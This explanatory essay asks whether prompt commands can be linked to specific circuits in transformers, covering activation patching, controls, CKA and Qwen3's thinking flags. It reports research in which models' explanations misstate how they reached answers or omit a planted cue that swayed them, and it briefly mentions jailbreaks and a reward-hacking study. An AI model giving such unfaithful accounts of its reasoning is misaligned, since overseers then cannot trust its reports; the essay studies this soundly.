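# Can a Prompt Command Be Tied to a Specific Circuit? What Activation Patching and Attribution Graphs Establish

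## How a prompt acts on a transformer, and what counts as a circuit

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text, the prompt, and computes a probability for every possible next fragment of text. Changing the prompt is often enough to get a different kind of answer, without retraining the model. People who write prompts use phrases such as "step by step" and "precise mode" for this purpose, and sometimes invented slash commands. A *prompt-level command* is any string of words or symbols that someone puts in a prompt to change how the model behaves without changing its weights (the numbers that training has fixed). People often say that a given command switches on a particular mechanism inside the model.

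Testing that belief is a task for *mechanistic interpretability*, which studies a network's internal computations and tries to relate them to its behaviour. Almost all current language models are transformers, an architecture introduced in 2017, so this section starts with what a transformer does with a prompt.

### From the prompt to the next token

A capable model should continue the prompt "Answer in French. The opposite of small is" with "grand". A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It doesn't cut according to meaning. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) notes that in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, "interpretability" becomes "interpret" and "ability", and the year 1776 becomes "1" and "776". An invented command like "/precisemode" will probably also become several tokens, none of which is the command on its own.

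Each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learned for it in training. The embedding is the starting value of the *residual stream*, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe this stream as a communication channel: it does no processing itself, and the layers exchange information only through it. One layer makes two additions to the vector x at a position:

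x′ = x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)

x″ = x′ + (output of the MLP)

Because layers only add to the stream, the last vector is the embedding plus everything the layers wrote. (The formulas leave out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.) Information stays in the stream unless a later component writes something that cancels it.

An *attention head* moves information between token positions. It does two separable jobs. Its QK part (for "query" and "key") determines which positions the head reads from, and its OV part ("output" and "value") determines what it copies from them. For a head working at position t, with s running over t and the positions before it:

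weight(t, s) = softmax over s of [ x(t)ᵀ · W_QK · x(s) / √d ]

output(t) = sum over s of [ weight(t, s) · W_OV · x(s) ]

Here W_QK and W_OV are matrices of fixed weights, d is the size of the head, and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. A head "attends" to a position when it gives that position a large weight. Elhage and colleagues found that if a single head in a one-layer model makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because W_QK determines where the head attends and W_OV separately determines the effect on the output.

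The *MLP* (multi-layer perceptron) is the part of each layer that transforms the vector at each position independently. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to produce a larger set of numbers, the neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each, and multiplies the results by another matrix to return to the original size. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, associate attention mainly with routing information, and MLPs with transforming it and retrieving facts. After the final layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into probabilities, which the program uses to pick the next token.

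In the French example, the last position holds "is", and the word "French" sits several positions earlier. MLPs never work across positions, so only attention heads can bring information about "French" to the last position, either directly or through the positions in between. (Inserting a command also shifts the later words along, which may matter a little in models that number their positions.) A transformer with no layers can learn that "Obama" often follows "Barack", as Elhage and colleagues note, but it predicts from the present token alone, so an earlier instruction could not affect its prediction. Some attention heads must therefore carry information from any command that works. Finding such heads confirms how transformers are built but does not yet identify anything particular to the command.

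### Every prompt changes the internal state

The prompt changes the model's *activations*, the numbers that its weights produce from the text. The weights stay fixed, and the computation starts over from them with the next prompt.

The claim that "this command changes the model's internal state" is therefore very weak. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) shows how weak by proving that in standard decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chat models, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last position. "Almost surely" means with probability one, provided the weights start from random values with a continuous distribution and go through any finite number of ordinary training steps.

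In outline, the proof starts from the fact that every component is a very smooth (*real-analytic*) function of the weights, so the distance between the two prompts' vectors is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with zero volume. One hand-built setting of the weights that gives the two prompts different vectors rules out the first option. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, then has zero probability of reaching a setting where the vectors match. Exceptions have to be built deliberately, for instance by giving two tokens the same embedding or by rounding the numbers coarsely. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six real models and found no two prompts with the same state. An appendix to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from internal states to output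 probabilities, so nearly any edit to a prompt changes those too, if only slightly.

Adding "precise mode" to a prompt changes the model's internal state, but so does adding "precise mood", an extra space, or unrelated text. Establishing a mechanism requires identifying which of the many internal changes produces the change in behaviour.

### Neurons, features and circuits

Looking for the relevant change neuron by neuron mostly fails, because a single neuron in a language model tends to respond strongly to several unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity. The usual explanation is *superposition*, in which the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but for far more that are *nearly* at right angles. A model can use these to represent more concepts, with a little interference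 between them. Each neuron then overlaps with many concepts. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes concepts as "smeared" over many neurons.

Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models. Barez and colleagues cite work in which neurons became polysemantic even though the network had enough of them to represent each feature separately, so polysemantic neurons don't prove that a model has too few neurons. Either way, a neuron is a poor unit for describing what a model represents.

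Researchers therefore work with *features*, which are directions or learned units in the model's activations that respond to a describable property of the text. To find them, researchers train auxiliary networks, such as sparse autoencoders or transcoders, that break activations down into a small number of active parts. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions of it in several languages. It reached its strongest values only when the bridge was present, which distinguishes it from a general "famous landmark" feature. When the researchers held it at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge".

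Of these results, only the last shows that the feature does anything. A feature that becomes more active whenever "step by step" appears in a prompt could be a by-product of the phrase, with no influence on the answer. Evidence of influence has limits too. Barez and colleagues note that a direction can steer a model towards or away from refusing requests, but this doesn't show that the direction is the model's only or complete representation of refusal.

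A *circuit* is a set of components or features, with the connections between them, that together carry out a computation. Formally, it is a subgraph made of some of the nodes and arrows in the full graph of the model's computation. Barez and colleagues distinguish two research programmes that use the word. One looks for a small set of heads and MLPs sufficient to reproduce an ability over a dataset of prompts. The other traces how features interact to produce the output for one prompt. The ambiguity matters for commands because "Precise mode activates a circuit" sounds like a statement about every prompt that contains the phrase "precise mode", which a trace of a single prompt cannot establish by itself.

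### A small circuit: the induction head

The best-known circuit in language models handles repetition. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the general pattern as [A][B] … [A] → [B], meaning that if B followed A earlier in the text, the model raises the probability of B when A appears again.

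In the textbook version, the circuit consists of two heads in different layers. At the position of "Sally", a *previous-token head* attends one step back, to "Aunt", and writes into the residual stream at "Sally" the information that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the final "Aunt", the *induction head*, in a later layer, forms a query that matches positions carrying that information, so its QK part gives "Sally" a large weight. Its OV part then copies the identity of the token there, which raises the logit for "Sally". A one-layer model can't do this, because the induction head has to read what the previous-token head has already written. The two heads are the nodes of the circuit, and the information passed from the first to the second is the connection between them.

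Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, examined this prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found both stages of the textbook account, but each involved a group of heads, and the matching was looser than the textbook's exact lookup. At the final "Aunt", the heads responded to "Sally" partly because it was a name and partly because it was the name of an aunt or uncle. The earlier stage paired first names with the titles before them, "Mr." as well as "Aunt".

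To check this, Kamath and colleagues took the most involved heads, between 3 and 10% of all heads, and removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" from what those heads used for matching. The repetition disappeared, and the model predicted generic names for aunts. They suspect they needed so many heads because others compensate when a few stop attending. When they held the attention of the remaining heads fixed, fewer than half as many were enough.

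Luger and colleagues found induction heads at all depths of the same model. Heads in early layers often copy literally, while some in the middle layers match tokens that are similar but not identical. One of these attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the two words rhyme. In that head, the approximate matching happens entirely in the QK part, and the OV part copies literally, as in a standard induction head.

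The same study gives a reason for caution about naming a head after a command. A head that earlier work had described as measuring the width of a line of text turned out to also join the halves of split words and split years. Its attention on years is strong from 1000 to 1986 and then stops, which nobody had guessed from the examples. The original label came from the task under study. A head that is active whenever a prompt contains "step by step" may likewise be doing something much more general.

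The evidence on induction is weaker for larger models. Olsson and colleagues described their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but they had mainly correlational evidence for the broader idea that induction heads account for most of what large models pick up from their prompts.

### Why behaviour does not fix the mechanism

We can know which outputs follow which prompts (behavioural knowledge) without knowing the internal steps that produce them (mechanistic knowledge). For example, if a thousand trials show that "precise mode" shortens a model's answers, we have solid behavioural knowledge but still know almost nothing about the mechanism.

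Cognitive scientists encountered the problem long before language models existed. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026) discusses Zenon Pylyshyn's distinction between weak and strong equivalence. Two systems are weakly equivalent if they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same algorithm and functional architecture to do so, which means that comparing outputs tests only for weak equivalence.

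Networks that perform a task about equally well can differ internally. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten training runs of one language model that differed only in random seed. For each run, they used a form of activation patching (replacing activations with those from another prompt) to look for the smallest set of attention heads that carried the answer to a task. The smallest set they found had one head in one run and five in another, though the two models scored 99% and 97% on the task.

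As an extreme case, they also built two tiny networks, one with feedback loops and one a simple chain, whose outputs have the same probabilities after a fixed delay. No number of input–output trials at that delay can tell the networks apart, but recording one internal unit distinguishes them with odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

A model's behaviour on a well-chosen prompt can still rule out some mechanisms, though it seldom leaves only one candidate. For example, Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by what they do on repeated sequences of random tokens, because a head that relies on which words usually go together would fail there.

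How different two mechanisms are also depends on the level of detail. *The Clock and the Pizza (2023)* reports that similar networks trained on the same clock-style arithmetic (8 + 6 = 2 on a twelve-hour dial) can learn qualitatively different algorithms, and that small changes in the architecture can change which one they learn. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks (2025)* argues that both algorithms are versions of one more abstract procedure. Both findings can be right because they describe the networks at different levels of detail, so anyone who says that two commands "use the same circuit" needs to specify the level.

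Examining a model's internals doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true), then enumerated every possible circuit in it. They found 85 that compute XOR perfectly on their own. Each could be interpreted as a system of logic gates in 535.8 ways on average, all consistent with its activations. The number of explanations grew with network size but shrank when one network had to learn several functions at once. Language models are much larger and also do many more things, so it is hard to extrapolate to them. Méloux and colleagues accept that toy networks may be misleading here, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size has to show it. They also allow that an explanation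 may not need to be unique if it predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. By that standard, an experimenter can hope to show that a circuit accounts for a command's effect, but needs a further argument that no other circuit would do as well before calling it *the* circuit.

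## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Take an invented example. Someone types "PRECISE MODE:" in front of factual questions to a chat model with public weights. Over 2,000 questions, the model makes 400 errors without the command and 280 with it. Given "The capital of Australia is", for instance, it continues with "Sydney" without the command and "Canberra" with it. The user says that "PRECISE MODE:" activates a fact-checking circuit. (The command, the model and the figures are all made up.)

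The user could be right, but no experiment could prove the user wrong yet, because nobody has said which parts of the model make up the fact-checking circuit. If the circuit means whatever becomes active when the command is in the prompt, the claim is true by definition, and it would be just as true of a command that made the model worse.

### What the user has to specify

To make the claim testable, the user has to name the exact model release, the exact string used as the command and its position in the prompt, the mechanism, the range of prompts, and the expected result of an intervention on the mechanism. The range of prompts matters because a command that helps with capital cities may do nothing for dates.

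The mechanism is the hard part, because the user needs a way to find it that doesn't involve the command. One option is to show the model true and false statements, with no command anywhere, and look for the attention heads it relies on to reject the false ones. Call that set of heads H. It now means something to say that "PRECISE MODE:" acts through H, since the command might turn out to act through other heads. A testable version of the claim could read:

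> In this release of the model, putting "PRECISE MODE:" before a one-sentence factual question lowers the error rate by changing the outputs of the heads in H. Resetting those outputs to their values on the same question without the command will remove at least half of the improvement. Resetting the outputs of the same number of other heads, from the same layers and of similar general importance, will remove less than a quarter.

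With the invented figures, resetting H should bring the errors from 280 back up to 340 or more, and resetting the comparison heads should leave them below 310. If the comparison heads matter as much as H, then H may just be important for everything the model does. If the errors stay near 280 when H is reset, the claim fails the test. H may still play a part, since other heads may compensate, as Kamath and colleagues suspected for repetition. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, argues that such a failure supports only the verdict "not established", and only for the pathway tested.

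In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) ask for much the same in the vocabulary of causal inference. The *estimand* is the exact quantity the experimenter wants to estimate, here the share of the improvement that disappears. The *intervention class* is the set of changes the experimenter may make, here resetting heads to their no-command values. The *equivalence class* is the set of explanations the experiment can't distinguish. Joshi and colleagues illustrate it with two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same and can be told apart only with a magnet. In the "PRECISE MODE:" test, "H checks facts" and "H makes the model avoid the most obvious answer" may well belong to the same class, because both predict fewer answers like "Sydney".

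The user should also write the prediction down before seeing any results. A mid-sized model can have around a thousand attention heads, and someone who resets them one at a time will find a few that seem to matter by chance. Eftekharizadeh's remedy is to divide the questions into three sets: one for developing the method, one for settling details such as the layer, and one that the experimenter analyses only once, at the end. The experimenter may not choose a layer because the intervention works there and then report that same success as the result.

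### Levels of claim

"Activates" can stand for claims of very different strength. The table puts them in order, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim about the command | Evidence it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The output changes | Answers to the same questions with the command, without it, and with an unrelated phrase in its place | Everything about the mechanism |
| Activations change | Recordings of the model's activations with and without the command | Whether any of the changes matter (nearly every edit to a prompt causes some) |
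| The instruction can be decoded | A classifier that detects the command from activations on new prompts | Whether the model uses that information |
| A component mediates the effect | The effect shrinks when the experimenter resets the component to its no-command value | Whether the component matters just as much for other prompts |
| The component is specific to this command | Resetting it does much less to other commands, and resetting similar components does much less to this one | How the command reaches the component, and how the component affects the answer |
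| The steps between are known | Interventions on each connection, with the predicted effect on the next step | Whether the same steps occur on other prompts |
| The result holds across wordings and models | The same tests on paraphrases, new questions and other models | Wordings and models that nobody has tried |

An investigator can establish a later row without establishing the earlier ones. A component can mediate an effect even if nobody has decoded the instruction from it, and someone can show that a command works on ten models without knowing the mechanism in any of them. But evidence for one row doesn't establish the next. Eftekharizadeh writes this as "present ≠ attributed ≠ perturbable ≠ causally used".

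The words "PRECISE MODE" are in the prompt, so a classifier should almost certainly be able to decode traces of them from the early layers. Joshi and colleagues work through the case of refusal. If the activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, because something in an earlier layer could be affecting both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations produces more refusals, that is better evidence, but it shows only that this change has this effect under the conditions of the test. The same change may not increase refusals on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusals).

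Specificity is harder to establish than it looks. Eftekharizadeh gave models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. Eftekharizadeh then asked the models to explain their answers and looked for evidence that the computation behind the explanation depended on which option the expert had named.

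The most promising result came from a direction in one model's activations that predicted the cue with an R² of 0.95 (1 is perfect). In all three repetitions, editing the activations along this direction changed the output more than editing them along a random direction with matching geometry. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure to scrambled labels, so that it carried no information about which option the expert had named. Editing along that direction produced 61 to 76% of the same effect, so the comparison with a random direction would have been misleading on its own. A fourth model passed the scrambled-label control on one measure, but the edits along the real and control directions differed in size, so the result is hard to interpret.

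A similar control for "PRECISE MODE:" would use another command, such as "CHEERFUL MODE:". Suppose that copying H's activations from a "PRECISE MODE:" run into a run without any command reduces the errors. If copying them from a "CHEERFUL MODE:" run reduces the errors just as much, H may respond to commands in general, or any change to H's activations may have this effect.

### pareto-lang

People make claims of this sort about real models. In 2025, Caspian Keyes published pareto-lang, a collection of commands such as `.p/reflect.trace{depth=complete, target=reasoning}` and `.p/anchor.recursive{level=5, persistence=0.92}`. In a forum post, *Transformer's Missing Native Rosetta Stone*, Keyes calls them "internal interpretability commands" and says that nobody designed them and that they emerged within the models during long tests of Claude, GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and others. The post presents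 them as an addition to existing interpretability tools and says they are not a breakthrough. The project page, *transformerOS*, makes a stronger claim, promising "unprecedented access to model internals", mainly in models with more than about 13 billion parameters.

Keyes's evidence is text that the models wrote. A companion post, *Symbolic Residue*, reports that the commands led to "noticeable shifts in behavior, attribution routing, and latent failure transparency". Readers can see a shift in behaviour in the replies, but they would need the activations to see a shift in attribution routing, meaning which parts of the model pass information to which. Neither post includes activation data. The project page also sorts failures under labels such as "QK-COLLAPSE" and "OV-MISFIRE". A fault in an attention head's QK part would show up in its attention pattern, which nobody can work out from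 a reply.

*Rosetta Stone Interpretability Examples*, a file that Keyes posted under the name caspiankeyes, includes a script that sends three of the commands to a model, together with a question about the decline of the Roman Empire. The expected output lists influences on the answer, including 0.72 for "historical training data" (with a confidence of 0.89), 0.58 for "economic theory" and 0.47 for "military history". The script calculates these scores from what the model's endpoint returns, and the public endpoints for Claude, GPT and Gemini return text, and sometimes token probabilities, but no activations. "Economic theory" also isn't a component of a neural network, so it's unclear what a score of 0.58 would measure.

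*transformerOS* also reports that one command reduced factual errors by 94%, but gives no sample size or baseline. If it gave both, the figure would be evidence that the command changes the output, which is the weakest claim in the table. Keyes's claim is close to the strongest because it concerns internal mechanisms in several families of models.

What Keyes saw has a simpler explanation. Language models learn from enormous amounts of code and follow instructions in almost any format. The command `.p/reflect.trace{depth=complete, target=reasoning}` consists of English words in a familiar arrangement. A programmer who had never seen it would probably guess that it asks for a full account of the reasoning, and a model that reads it the same way will write one. It can also write scores and a diagram if the command seems to ask for them. This may also explain how the commands "emerged", since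 a model asked repeatedly about its inner workings is quite likely to suggest notation like this.

Even if these commands are ordinary instructions, they affect what happens inside the model, as any instruction does. The two explanations differ on whether the commands have a special connection to the model's internals, and they lead to different predictions. If the commands are ordinary instructions, a plain request such as "Explain each step of your reasoning and where it comes from" should work about as well, and replacing the words with nonsense while keeping the punctuation should ruin the effect. If `persistence=0.92` instead sets some quantity inside the model, changing it to 0.46 should change that quantity by a measurable amount. DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models, so someone with enough hardware could check.

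### What a model's account of itself is worth

pareto-lang relies on models being able to report what happens inside them. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, compared such a report with the internals for a simple sum. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it correctly answered 95. When they asked how it got there, it described the method that children learn at school: add the ones (6 + 9 = 15), carry the 1, then add the tens (3 + 5 + 1 = 9).

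The attribution graph for the sum (a diagram of how much each active feature contributes to the output) looked quite different, with two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer, going from features for "something near 36" and "something near 60" to a feature for sums near 92. The other found only the last digit, using what seems to be a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. Lindsey and colleagues found the same features when they traced the answer in the conversation where the model then described carrying the 1.

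Lindsey and colleagues treat their graphs as hypotheses, and found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, but they did test the last-digit path with an experiment. The "6 + 9" features are also active when the model works out the year of publication in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced these features with the ones for "9 + 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, as it should if the features determine the last digit. The graph might still have missed a step that carries the 1, and the first step in the model's own account (6 + 9 = 15) does fit the last-digit path, but the model never mentioned estimating the rough size of the answer.

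Lindsey and colleagues suggest that models learn to add and to *explain* addition through different processes. The explanations imitate those in the training data, where people describe carrying the 1, but nothing in training forces the model to add that way.

Eftekharizadeh's experiment has a similar gap. The expert's supposed verdict changed a large share of the answers, but in three of the four models, at most 1.8% of the explanations attributed the answer to it (6.4% in the fourth). A model computes its explanation after it has produced the answer, and can build a plausible story from the answer alone. Eftekharizadeh adds that the model might use the information in forming its explanation without mentioning it. A model's account is therefore weak evidence both that a cause it mentions affected the answer and that a cause it omits did not.

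In 2026, Jack Lindsey inserted vectors for particular concepts into a model's residual stream and asked the model about them, and the results suggest that large models have some limited access to their own states. The effect may not be general. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports a failed replication and tentatively attributes the ability to the way Anthropic trains its largest models. That explanation would support pareto-lang a little, because Claude is one of the models that Keyes tested. But an experimenter who inserts a concept can check the model's report against it, while a `.p/reflect.trace` report has no known right answer to check against. Noticing a concept is also a much simpler task than tracing which components influenced an answer.

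### Commands that training put in

Some commands are more likely to have a mechanism of their own. Users of Alibaba's Qwen3 models can choose between a direct answer and a long chain of reasoning followed by an answer, using the flags /no_think and /think. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says the developers fine-tuned the models on examples of both. When the user's message ended in /think, the reply contained a block of reasoning and then the answer, and when it ended in /no_think, the reasoning block was empty. Some examples left out /think because thinking is the default. *KAT-V1* (2025) reports a similar design for another model, with one trigger token for thinking and one for not thinking.

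Training like this gives a reason to expect a dedicated mechanism, because the examples reward different behaviour after each flag and gradient descent favours weights that respond to the difference. But the same examples could lead the model either to form a new circuit just for the flag or to connect the flag to whatever it already uses for requests like "just give me the answer", in which case the mechanism isn't specific to the flag.

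The string has very little effect without the training. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a related model with only one mode, kept reasoning when researchers added /no_think to questions. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, its average reply shrank from over 9,000 tokens to 7,950, and its accuracy fell by 6.66 points, or about two problems. On three other benchmarks, its accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points. The difference is much larger in Qwen3-8B, which has both modes. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) gives its accuracy on AIME24 as 63% with thinking and 24% without, with average lengths of 11,394 and 4,062 tokens. Some reasoning still remains in the no-think replies.

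Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closer to a mechanism in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They identified a small set of attention heads in Qwen3 that attend to the empty reasoning block and help to keep the model in no-think mode. However, they used a software setting that inserts the empty block directly, rather than typing /no_think. When a user types the flag, the model presumably writes the empty block itself, as in its training examples, and the heads then attend to it. If so, /no_think activates these heads only indirectly, through text the model writes.

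The same study shows why a claim has to name an exact release. Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B further on mathematics, with the empty block always in place. Its replies grew from 2,700 to 7,200 tokens, and its activations moved a little over halfway towards think mode. After this training, the same block held back reasoning less than before.

*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) compared the circuits in Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off. Turning thinking on didn't activate any single group of reasoning heads, while turning it off brought in many more heads. This is nearly the reverse of what we'd expect if /think switched on a reasoning circuit and /no_think left it off. Disabling some of the heads that appeared only in the no-think circuits improved scores on several benchmarks. These heads may not be the ones Zhu and colleagues found, since a head can help solve a problem without attending to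 the block that sets the mode.

The makers of Qwen3 trained it on examples that tie certain commands to particular behaviours, but no such examples are known for "PRECISE MODE:". The default explanation is that the model treats the phrase as an ordinary request for accuracy, and only measurements inside the model could show that the phrase does anything more.

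## Comparing activations with and without the command

In the invented example, adding the prefix "PRECISE MODE:" reduces a model's errors on 2,000 questions from 400, with no prefix, to 280. The command makes the prompt longer, tells the model to do something, uses capitals and mentions precision. Any of these differences could reduce the errors, and all of them change the activations. The experimenter should therefore find out which ones affect the answers before recording activations.

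### Controls on the behaviour

Suppose the experimenter runs the same questions with four more prefixes and gets these results, which are also invented:

| Prefix | What it tests | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 400 |
| "PRECISE MODE:" | The command | 280 |
| "Answer accurately:" | A paraphrase | 285 |
| "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" | A neutral instruction | 310 |
| A meaningless string with as many tokens | Length alone | 385 |
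| "CARELESS MODE:" | The opposite instruction | 330 |

The neutral instruction alone removes 90 of the 120 errors, leaving 30 that the request for precision could account for. The exact string matters little, since the paraphrase does nearly as well as the command. Even "CARELESS MODE:" produces fewer errors than no prefix, perhaps because it also signals that a task follows.

These results would make the earlier test of the heads in H too easy. The prediction was that resetting H to its no-command values would bring the errors back up to at least 340, but H could pass by responding to instructions in general. A better test would be to reset H to its values under "ANSWER THE QUESTION:" and predict that at least half of the remaining 30-error reduction will disappear, which means 295 errors or more.

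A difference of 30 could also be luck. Because both prefixes are used with the same questions, the only informative questions are those answered correctly with one prefix and incorrectly with the other. If "PRECISE MODE:" corrects 80 answers and spoils 50, the expected chance variation is about √130, or 11, and the difference of 30 is 2.6 times that. If it corrects 165 and spoils 135, the difference is still 30 but only 1.7 times the chance variation, and luck would produce a difference at least that large about one time in twelve.

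The experimenter also needs to sample each answer repeatedly. In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o each question in a set of hard science questions 100 times per wording. The answers varied even at temperature zero, a setting meant to remove randomness. Changing "Please answer" to "I order you to answer" raised or lowered accuracy on single questions by up to 60 percentage points, but the effects balanced out over the whole set. Someone who picks the question on which "PRECISE MODE:" works best and looks for a circuit there may be studying an effect that doesn't hold across other questions.

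The meaningless string is a sensible precaution because even meaningless text can affect a model's performance. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* that long rows of characters such as slashes can improve mathematics scores. They placed the row between the system prompt and the question, and averaged five runs. All six models improved on both sets of problems, though often by very little. On one set, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct went from 41.8 to 42.1%, and DS-Math-7B-instruct from 39.5 to 42.1%.

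Their explanation is that the slashes take some attention weight away from the real tokens and, because they are all alike, contribute nearly the same vector each time:

new attention output ≈ λ · (old output) + a nearly constant shift

Here λ is the fraction of the original weight that the real tokens keep. Fewer activations in the first layer's MLP are then near zero, which Shi and colleagues think helps with reasoning.

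*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) compares a request for academic citations with a neutral instruction, "Be specific and detailed", because any longer answer has room for more citations. It also notes that its reference condition is a bare question, so comparisons with it contrast asking for something with asking for nothing.

The same controls work for activations. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a reminder meant to stop models from seeing correlations that aren't there, and compares it with a placeholder reminder of similar length. Both reminders changed features related to instructions and text structure, but only the real one substantially increased the activation of features for analytical and causal reasoning. Without the placeholder, all these changes would have looked like effects of the real reminder's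 content. *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), on adding worked examples to a prompt, recommends a control with random text of equal length. This requires one extra run of the model per question. Without it, a correlation between activation shifts and performance may be spurious or even have the wrong sign.

The opposite instruction is the hardest to choose. "Don't be precise" still mentions precision, which helps separate the effect of the instruction from that of the word. But Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that telling a model not to mention something can make it more likely to come up, especially after a long stretch of distracting text. "CARELESS MODE:" avoids the word but introduces the idea of carelessness, so it's worth running both.

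### Centered kernel alignment

After choosing the prefixes, the experimenter can record the residual stream at every token of a question, with and without the command. At each layer, this gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each token and a column for each dimension. The tables may have thousands of columns, so researchers often reduce the comparison to one number.

A popular choice is *centered kernel alignment* (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) for comparing neural networks with each other. The first step is to subtract each column's mean, so that every column averages zero over the tokens. Then:

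CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖ )

The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. CKA runs from 0 to 1. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes it more intuitively as the cosine of the angle between two tables, one for each run, that list how similar every token is to every other token. CKA stays high if the tokens that resembled each other without the command still do with it.

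For example, three tokens might have the values 1, 2 and 3 in a single dimension when there is no command. If command A changes them to 6, 7 and 8, centring turns both sets into −1, 0 and 1, and CKA is exactly 1. If command B changes them to 2, 3 and 1, the centred values are 0, 1 and −1, and CKA is (−1)² / (2 × 2) = 0.25. CKA is lower for command B even though it moved no value by more than 2, while command A moved every value by 5.

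CKA therefore does not detect a vector that the command adds equally at every token. This is a serious gap, because adding one vector at every token is a standard way to steer a model's behaviour. If a command worked the same way, CKA at that layer would show no change.

CKA is also unchanged by rotations and uniform rescaling of the activations. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) explains why this helps in comparing separately trained networks, where the fifth neuron of one need not correspond to the fifth neuron of the other. Within a single model, however, the fifth neuron is the same neuron in both runs, and the next layer's weights are fixed, so rotating the activations would usually change what that layer computes. A drop in CKA also doesn't show which features changed.

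### Usama and Chang's comparison of system prompts

Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, used CKA to measure how deeply system prompts (instructions that come before the user's message) change a model's activations. They ran 17 models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 100 queries, with 20 system prompts and with none. They counted a layer as changed if its CKA with the no-prompt run, averaged over the queries, was below 0.95. They call the share of changed layers "penetration depth".

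For comparison, CKA averaged 0.997 when the prompts were identical, with a standard deviation of 0.003. Usama and Chang say their threshold is about 300 standard deviations below this average, but by their own figures it is about 16, which is still a large gap. The table shows the averages for the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters.

| Category | Example | Layers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a Shakespearean actor. Respond in iambic pentameter." | 50.3% |
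| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% |
| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% |

Prompt length doesn't explain the order, since the safety prompts were longer on average than the persona prompts (15.0 tokens against 13.8). The order also held in the two largest models. The percentages depend on the threshold. For OLMo-2-7B, an average of 54.5% of layers counted as changed across all 20 prompts with a threshold of 0.90, and 81.8% with 0.99.

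Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them, and that this helps explain why jailbreaks work. A simpler explanation for the low figure is that the queries covered factual recall, reasoning, creative writing and instruction following, which give a model little to refuse. A working safety instruction should change very little on ordinary topics, whereas an instruction to play a Shakespearean actor should change every answer. Repeating the measurement with harmful requests would be more informative.

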